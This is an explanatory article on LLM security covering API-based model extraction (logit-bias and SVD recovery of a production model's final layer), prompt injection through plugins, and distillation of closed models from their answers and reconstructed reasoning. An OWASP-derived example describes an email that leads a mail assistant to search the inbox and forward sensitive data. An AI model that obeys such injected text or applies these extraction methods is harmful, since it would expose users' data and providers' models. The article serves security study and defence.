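# Model theft through API extraction and the security of LLM plugin ecosystems

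## What an API and an extension expose

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the model files on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive its output. Model extraction means learning a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from this output, without access to its files.

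An extension is any third-party plugin, tool server, skill or browser add-on that supplies text or actions to a model or sits between it and the user. Extensions let a model search a mailbox, edit a company's documents or run code, using permissions that the user granted. This raises a different problem from the one APIs raise, because someone who can insert text into what the model reads may be able to use those permissions too.

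The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023) listed "model theft" and "insecure plugin design" among the ten most critical risks for LLM applications. The 2025 edition dropped both names. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers copying a model through its API, along with overload and runaway bills, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers extensions that can do more than their job requires. The 2026 edition ranks excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

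### From a prompt to probabilities

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes these lists through successive layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called parameters. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

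The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum would be 11.11, and the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program running the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

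At minimum, an API returns the finished text. It may also return log-probabilities ("logprobs"), the natural logarithms of those percentages, for the few most likely tokens or for more. In the toy example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the original logits, so a customer who receives log-probabilities also has the raw scores, up to an unknown constant added to every score. Some APIs also accept a setting called logit bias, which lets the customer raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. Both features have legitimate uses, such as checking a classifier's confidence. They also reveal a good deal about the model's underlying arithmetic, and OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption advises providers to restrict or obscure them.

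Newer models also produce a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Providers now mostly hide it or return a summary. A trace doesn't reveal parameters the way log-probabilities can, but it shows how the model reached its answer, which helps anyone who wants to train another model to do the same.

### Copying a model from its answers

What counts as a copy depends on the copier's aim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out the possible aims for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The most demanding is to recover the exact parameters. A weaker aim is fidelity, which requires the copy to give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes, over a chosen range of inputs. Accuracy is weaker still, and requires only that the copy be as good at the task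 as the original.

Fidelity and accuracy differ as measures once the original model makes errors. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, a copy that agrees with it on all 100 has perfect fidelity but also gets ten wrong. A copy that gets 95 right is more accurate, but it must disagree with the original on at least five images. A thief who wants a free substitute would choose the second copy, while an attacker who wants to test a message before sending it past a spam filter needs the first kind, because it fails where that particular filter fails. Jagielski and colleagues call these two motives theft and reconnaissance.

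A copier cannot recover a model's exact parameters from its answers alone, however many queries they send, because many different sets of parameters produce identical answers. In a common type of network, one can double every number going into a neuron and halve every number coming out of it without changing the network's output for any input. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. The best a copier can do is find one of these equivalent sets, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction. The resulting model does everything the original does, so this limit gives the owner little protection.

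For small models the copier can simply solve for the parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for the cloud services of the time, which let customers train a model on their own data and charge other people for its predictions. One of the most popular models was logistic regression. It takes d input numbers x₁ to x_d, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the total z into a probability:

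p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Anyone who receives p can recover z, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries determine the model.

Extracting a logistic regression model with two inputs takes three queries. Suppose a lender's model returns p = 0.119 for the input (0, 0). Then z = ln(p/(1 − p)) = −2, which equals the bias b because both inputs are zero. For (1, 0) the model returns 0.269, so z = −1 and the first weight is 1. For (0, 1) it returns 0.047, so z = −3 and the second weight is −1. The attacker now has all three parameters and can compute any later prediction without paying for another query.

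On the data sets Tramèr and colleagues tried, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. Against Amazon's live service, they needed 650 queries for one model and 1,485 for another, and the slower attack took about two and a half minutes. The targets were models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on how much data it was trained on, so spending more on training data gives the owner no extra protection.

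An API can make copying harder by returning only the category and leaving out the probability. Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks that used only these category labels. The attacks needed up to a hundred times as many queries, but still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model.

None of this scales easily to an LLM. Tramèr and colleagues copied a neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations are nonlinear and no formula solves them, so they had to search for parameters that fit the network's answers, adjusting a guess little by little. With one query per parameter, the copy matched the original on 98.7% of test inputs; with five per parameter, or 11,125 queries, it matched on 99.96%. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take 500 billion queries. An LLM might need fewer, since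 a long answer can carry far more numbers than the five probabilities this network returned. The search is a more serious problem. It can settle on parameters that no small adjustment improves but that still don't match the original, and with billions of unknowns in dozens of stacked layers, there is no known way to steer it to the right ones from answers alone.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no general extraction method can work efficiently on every network. They constructed two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. An ordinary image pixel can take 256 values, so with k = 10, a network only 30 neurons wide would need about 10²⁴ queries. Such a network can return zero nearly everywhere, and the copier has to find by chance the tiny region where it doesn't. These networks are a worst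 case built to be hard, so the result doesn't show that a trained LLM is equally hard to extract. In the same paper, the researchers recovered the weights of ordinary two-layer networks directly from high-precision outputs.

Attackers still have two options against large models. The first is to target a part of the model whose mathematics is simple, such as the step in an LLM from the last internal vector to the logits, which is plain linear algebra. The second is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) to achieve accuracy without recovering the teacher's parameters. Jagielski and colleagues had already done something close to distillation with an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion proprietary labelled images. They took unlabelled pictures from a public collection of 1.3 million and used the classifier's answers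 as labels.

### How an extension acts for the user

The application presents an extension, such as a plugin or a tool server, to the model as text. It adds a tool description to the context, which is everything the model receives as input before it produces the next token. The description covers what the tool does and how to call it. The model can only produce tokens, so if a tool seems useful for the user's request, it writes a call containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The application recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then either answers the user or writes another call.

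The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model's application to outside tools and data, gives this exchange a common format. A skill, a folder of instructions and often scripts for one kind of task, enters the context as text in much the same way. A browser add-on may not need any of these mechanisms, because it can read the page where the conversation takes place.

The model picks the action and the application carries it out, usually with credentials the user supplied when installing the extension. A mail service that receives a request with valid credentials cannot check whether the user wanted it. Some extensions are riskier because they have more access than they need. OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes one that should read a single user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's.

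The same entry gives the example of a personal assistant that has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. The developer chose an off-the-shelf plugin that can also send messages, although summaries don't require that. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. When the user asks for the morning's summary, the model reads that email along with the rest and next writes a call to search the inbox.

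The attacker's email is a prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that the model follows as if its user had written it. The assistant has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The attacker needed only an email address and a plugin with a send function that nobody had asked for. He never had the user's password or touched the mail server.

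OWASP sorts the causes of such accidents into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The mailbox assistant has all three, since it also sends messages without asking. In the announcement of the 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so he isn't neutral, though the ranking did draw on thousands of incidents.

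### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs offer no place to put such a fix. A prompt is one sequence of tokens, and the model uses all of it, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and the attacker's email, to predict the next token. An application can label the email as untrusted, and training can teach the model to give labelled text less weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow the attacker's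 instructions, sometimes much less likely, but they don't rule it out. David C concludes that an LLM is an "inherently confusable" deputy, whereas developers can repair a conventional program with this flaw.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They defined a measure of how well a model separates the two, built a data set to estimate it and evaluated a range of models. None achieved high separation. The usual remedies, rewording the prompt and further training, either failed to help much or made the models less useful. The study tested 2024 models on single prompts, and later models may well score better. Still, prompt injection remains first on OWASP's 2026 list.

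The weakness may not be permanent, although David C's wording suggests it is. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the embeddings of data, so that data and instructions are represented differently from the first layer onwards. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, and the altered models scored better on Zverev and colleagues' measure even without special safety training. This still falls far short of the guarantee a parameterised query gives, and the application must know beforehand which text is data.

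David C advises developers to decide what to connect by assuming that an injection will sometimes succeed and that, in the worst case, the attacker will have direct access to the model's tools. With the mailbox assistant, anyone who can email the user could then search the inbox and send mail from it.

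## Recovering a model's final layer through its API

In late 2023, a customer of OpenAI's API could work out the last layer of some of the company's models for a few dollars. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack exploited the linear step from an LLM's last internal vector to its logits. Google and OpenAI had both changed their APIs by early March 2024, so the attack no longer works as they ran it. The mathematics behind it still holds for almost every LLM and affects what a provider can safely return.

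### Why the outputs reveal the width

Before it produces a token, an LLM has boiled the prompt down to one list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The number d is the hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width. The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Multiplying the two gives the list of logits z:

z = Wh

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimensions of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. The list of logits is therefore far longer than the hidden vector it is computed from, and most of it is redundant.

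A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 makes the redundancy visible. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. Three prompts might then give:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2, −5 |

The attacker sees only the right-hand column, but can still work out that the third list equals twice the first minus the second. The first two lists are independent, and every further prompt will also give some combination of them. Lists of four numbers could fill a four-dimensional space, but these all lie on a plane inside it, so the hidden dimension is 2.

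In a real model, rounding errors make these relations inexact, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the perpendicular directions along which the collected lists vary and gives each direction a size, called its singular value. For the three lists above, the singular values are 8.03, 6.29 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last one tiny instead of zero, so the attacker counts the values before the drop to near zero.

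Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on open models, whose hidden dimensions are public. Pythia 1.4B has a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each new prompt's output added another sizeable singular value up to 2,048 prompts, and further prompts added none. The method was off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because the other eleven had almost no effect at the model's normal precision.

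### Why the layer itself comes out scrambled

The same lists also give away W, up to a point. In the toy example the attacker can write the first two lists side by side as a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This isn't W, but it equals W multiplied by the matrix G whose columns are the two secret hidden vectors. G is invertible, meaning that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes its effect. And since

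(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh,

a model with WG as its final layer, and with earlier layers adjusted to produce G⁻¹h, would give exactly the same logits as the original for every prompt. No query can tell the two apart. It is the same kind of ambiguity as doubling the numbers going into a neuron and halving those coming out. Carlini and colleagues proved that for standard transformers, the network design behind most LLMs, nobody can recover W exactly from the logits.

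They used the SVD output, which is more accurate than the raw lists, and measured its error against the true W after solving for the best G. On the six open models, the typical error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

### Rebuilding the logits from five log-probabilities

No production API that the team knew of returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a logit bias of up to 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Customers use this bias to block words or steer the output, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five and read its log-probability.

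Subtracting the bias afterwards isn't enough to get the original score back. A log-probability is the token's logit minus ln N, where N is the sum in the softmax function, and raising one token's score changes N for all of them. The way out is to leave the most likely token, R, alone and read its log-probability from the same answer. With a bias B on token i, the two log-probabilities are:

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − ln N

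y_R = z_R − ln N

Subtracting the second from the first cancels ln N, and subtracting B leaves zᵢ − z_R. The attacker learns how far each token's logit lies below the top one, which determines all the logits up to an unknown additive constant.

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and the API shows only the top two log-probabilities. Adding a bias of 10 to the last token makes it the most likely, and the API returns −0.0005 for it and −8.0005 for the first token. Subtracting the bias from the difference of 8 gives −2, which is the last token's original logit minus the first's.

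Each query shows five tokens, one of which is the reference token, so it reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for one prompt. If the hidden dimension is 4,096, the attacker needs the full list of logits for at least that many prompts, or about 102 million queries. Measuring only the hidden dimension takes around 4.2 million queries, because slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt are enough. Each query is only a few tokens long, and the team reduced the number of queries further by reading log-probabilities at several positions in one answer.

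### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues had permission to attack five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
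| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the final layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total. The widely quoted figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is an estimate for the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much. The researchers extracted only the widths of the three newer models, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI checked the results, which rarely happens with academic attacks on commercial models. It confirmed that all five widths were right and that the extracted weights of the older models were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from the unavoidable scrambling. It also asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths.

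Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of the model's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit, since any corrupted output adds a spurious dimension, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two. Models of that width usually have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token.

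The upper limit is sound, but the guess of 4,096 looks weaker because model widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656.

### Detecting a silent change of model

Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak would help customers more than it would hurt providers. The flat region in which a model's outputs lie (the plane in the toy example) depends on W, and two models will almost never share it. In tests on the small open model Pythia 70M, an output from one training checkpoint didn't lie in the region of the checkpoint before or after it.

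A customer can therefore check for unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but stay in the same region, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the region moves, the final layer has changed, as it would after full retraining. The same test could expose a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, although slight retraining would hide the model's origin.

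*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test for changes behind an API. The test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token with its log-probabilities. Identical requests return slightly different values, partly because servers process them in batches with other people's, so the method compares averages over several requests. On open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. The team monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes across 14 endpoints. Unlike the 2024 test, this one doesn't try to identify the kind of change, and a new graphics card can trigger it as well as a new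 model.

### The disclosure and the fixes

The team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The team had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it had never offered a logit bias.

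Both companies restricted the use of logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reported, so a promoted token no longer shows up among them and the subtraction fails. The attack is still possible but takes more queries. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model switches to it. The bias at which it switches equals the gap between the two logits, and a binary search finds it quickly. The best version Carlini and colleagues devised needed 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times the quarter of a query needed with log-probabilities.

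This route was still open more than a year later. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the top token's log-probability, and uses the halving search to recover other tokens' log-probabilities in order to reconstruct hidden prompts rather than weights. Finlayson and colleagues had also pointed out in 2024 that most of the extra expense falls on whoever first maps the region in which a model's outputs lie. That person may publish the map, and anyone who has it needs logits for only d tokens of a new output and can calculate the rest algebraically.

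Removing logit bias would stop the attack but hurt customers who rely on it. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the logits, which makes the model less useful, and padding the final layer with fake dimensions, which hides its width with little effect on the outputs. They used padding to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024. They also proposed replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which they expected to prevent the attack, though work from 2026 has complicated that proposal.

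### What one layer is worth

A thief who has W can't run the model, because W only turns hidden vectors into logits and the layers that compute those vectors remain unknown. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, W contains about 410 million numbers, roughly 6% of the total. The earlier layers are harder to recover because each contains a nonlinear step, and the argument about flat planes fails at the first one. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past the nonlinearity and no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer.

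Knowing the width has some value to a competitor, though it wouldn't improve the competitor's own model. Width usually correlates with a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret, and repeated measurements would show when a provider had switched to a smaller model. The result mattered mainly because the attack extracted exact information from a widely used product. Earlier attacks that recovered parameters precisely had worked only on small networks, under conditions no commercial LLM would meet.

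### Later attempts to get further

An attacker could then try to remove most of the scrambling. Almost all LLMs rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final layer, so every hidden vector lies on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse within the flat region. An attacker who found the ellipse would know W up to rotations and reflections, a much smaller ambiguity.

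Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipse for a model with one million parameters and estimated the requirements for larger ones. Finding the ellipse takes about d²/2 outputs, where d is the model's width, compared with about d for the flat region. For gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650, that is 10.8 million outputs, which would cost about $150,000. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the time needed to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of d. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking that number too seriously.

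They propose using this difficulty to verify outputs. A provider could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check whether a disputed output came from the model. An outsider can't easily fake such an output, whereas anyone who has found the flat region can produce logits that lie in it. The scheme needs log-probabilities, and it is secure only as long as nobody has found a faster way to fit the ellipse.

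Another approach looks for regularities across whole sequences instead of trying to recover W. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that a large table of a model's logits over many sequences is also close to low-rank, with a few hundred patterns accounting for most of it. For the open model OLMo-7b, this structure was enough to generate a continuation of one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an algorithm with access to logits can learn any model with this property in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the model's dimensions rather than exponentially.

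This algorithm is the most serious challenge so far to the idea that the mathematics of extraction works for only one layer, because it copies what the model does without needing its parameters. It runs in polynomial time, but that can still be far too long in practice, and it needs logits that providers mostly no longer give out.

Withholding probabilities may not be enough if the API still reveals the order of the tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, recovered an approximation of W from complete rankings of the vocabulary alone. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings across many prompts, their rows in W are probably similar, and enough such correlations show the layer's overall shape. The singular values of the rankings also drop sharply after position d, which reveals the width.

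Letting users ban tokens also reveals the ranking. An attacker can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, ban that as well, and so on. Carlini and colleagues had suggested such a ban list as a replacement for logit bias, though exploiting this weakness would be laborious. Finlayson and colleagues used up to 65,536 rankings of a 50,304-token vocabulary in their test on Pythia 70M, and collecting all of those one token at a time would take 3.3 billion queries. They propose revealing only the top of the ranking. For Pythia 70M, the recovered layer was no closer to the real one than a sister model's layer was until the API showed about 16,000 tokens. Limiting the length of the ban list should have the same effect.

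### Which APIs still return log-probabilities

Surveys from 2025 differ slightly on which providers still gave access to log-probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still did, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and got log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach. These included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models, whose final layers anyone can download. Their count is the better evidence on xAI because it rests on actual requests. By June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described access to token probabilities as increasingly rare and presumed that providers were guarding against attacks like these.

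The endpoints in the OpenRouter survey returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. The 2024 attack doesn't work with so few unless a bias can change which tokens appear, but even a short list can leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes of the input that the query wasn't about.

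Withdrawing log-probabilities also removes customers' cheapest way to notice that a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a partial substitute that uses only the first token of each answer, which every API has to return.

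## Training a student model on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs, needs only the teacher's answers, so it works even through an API that returns no log-probabilities. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The training is the same without the owner's permission, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls that use "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) to distinguish it from authorised use.

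### Matching probabilities and matching text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They built on the idea that a classifier's probabilities carry more information than the correct label. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". A student can learn from that difference, which the label "BMW" doesn't show.

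Such small probabilities hardly affect training unless something enlarges them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

In the toy example with logits 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to 51%, 31% and 19%. The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets:

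L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

In the example at T = 1, a student that assigns each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.83 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

One of their experiments shows how much a student can learn from the extra information. They trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, after removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student's only information about 3s was the probability the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. Once the researchers had corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

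A closed API rarely gives out the probabilities this method needs. The copier can still collect text and train the student to make that text likely. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's answer, so a 500-token answer supplies 500 predictions to train on. If the API samples tokens at T = 1, about 67 answers in 100 will begin with the first token of the example, 24 with the second and 9 with the third. Averaged over many answers, the text loss therefore equals the cross-entropy loss and has the same minimum. Training on text requires more queries, because one answer reveals a single draw from the distribution, while a list of probabilities would reveal all of it. In practice a copier asks each question once or a few times and relies on similar questions for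 the missing information.

Restricting log-probabilities and logit bias, which stopped the cheap attack on the final layer, therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

### What a copier can collect

Plain answers are the easiest data to get, while reasoning traces are more valuable but harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, identifies a third kind of data, the teacher's judgements about which answers are better and why. A copier can have the student answer a question several times, ask the teacher to grade the attempts, and use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards the attempts that scored well. A grade contains far less information than a worked solution, but this method trains the student on its own attempts, including mistakes it would not be trained on if it used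 only the teacher's text.

Someone copying an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, wants the whole trajectory, which records each call the teacher made, what the tool returned, and what the teacher did next. A programming trajectory might include a failed test and the teacher's fix. The final answer would show only the working code, so a student trained on it alone would learn little about finding bugs.

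### From Alpaca to reasoning data

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B further on them, a step called fine-tuning. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

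That result made a commercial model look very cheap to copy, an impression Gudibande and colleagues tested in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and habit of following instructions, but they fell well short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. The raters mostly missed these weaknesses because confident, well-organised answers look right to people who don't check them. More imitation data did little to close the gap, but a larger base model helped.

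The imitation models did better when their training data focused on one narrow task, such as answering one kind of factual question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead in general ability by pretraining a stronger base model, but that two groups with equally good base models could cheaply copy each other's behaviour. The second conclusion has held up better, since strong base models have become free to download.

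DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone read and train on the model's traces. It also made its own student models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which contained reasoning. It did not use reinforcement learning on the student models. The results below, from DeepSeek's report on R1, are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME 2024, a harder American school competition with 30 problems.

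| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers and another through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The second scored 25 points lower on AIME. For a developer with a mid-sized model, training it on a stronger model's reasoning was both cheaper and more effective than having it discover the methods itself.

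A few days later, Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) how little data might be enough. They selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model that still displayed its thinking. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, or one more problem solved out of 30 than with the 1,000 examples under the same conditions.

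### Why traces teach more than answers

An LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A student trained only on answers has to learn to get from a hard question to its solution within that limit. A reasoning trace breaks the solution into steps small enough for the student, and each step the student writes becomes input for the next. Training on traces also teaches the student to write out intermediate results and check them before answering, which carries over to new problems. Since a program can verify the answers to maths problems, the copier can discard traces that end in a wrong answer.

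Better data is only part of the explanation. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the s1 student must have relied largely on what Qwen had learned in pretraining. The base models of 2025 had seen far more mathematics and code than the LLaMA models Gudibande and colleagues used, so the two generations of experiments differ in their base models as well as their training data.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates some of these effects on artificial school maths problems, where a program can check every step. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained without traces got 25% right, one trained on traces with some sentences shuffled got 75%, and one trained on traces from different problems got 20%. Writing more words before the answer therefore doesn't explain the benefit, since the traces from different problems added words too. A trace has to contain useful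 intermediate work, but the whole argument needn't be valid.

### Reconstructing the reasoning from the answer

If a student can learn from imperfect traces, hiding a model's reasoning protects it less than it appears to, because a copier may be able to make up traces that are good enough. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, using a method they call trace inversion. They trained a model to take a question, its answer and optionally a summary, and write the reasoning that might have led to the answer. They could train it on an open model's visible traces and then apply it to a closed model's outputs.

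The closed model they targeted was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which reveals answers and short reasoning summaries. Sending it 10,000 queries cost $173. The student in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. "R1-Weak" is the researchers' name for DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

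| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Weak's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
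| GPT-5.4 mini traces reconstructed with R1-Weak's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 overstates the method's benefit, because the lower score comes from a student that training on answers alone had made worse. The gain over the original student is 4.8 points. Training on R1's freely available traces produced the same JEEBench score without using GPT-5.4 mini. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a copier who already has R1 gains little from the closed model.

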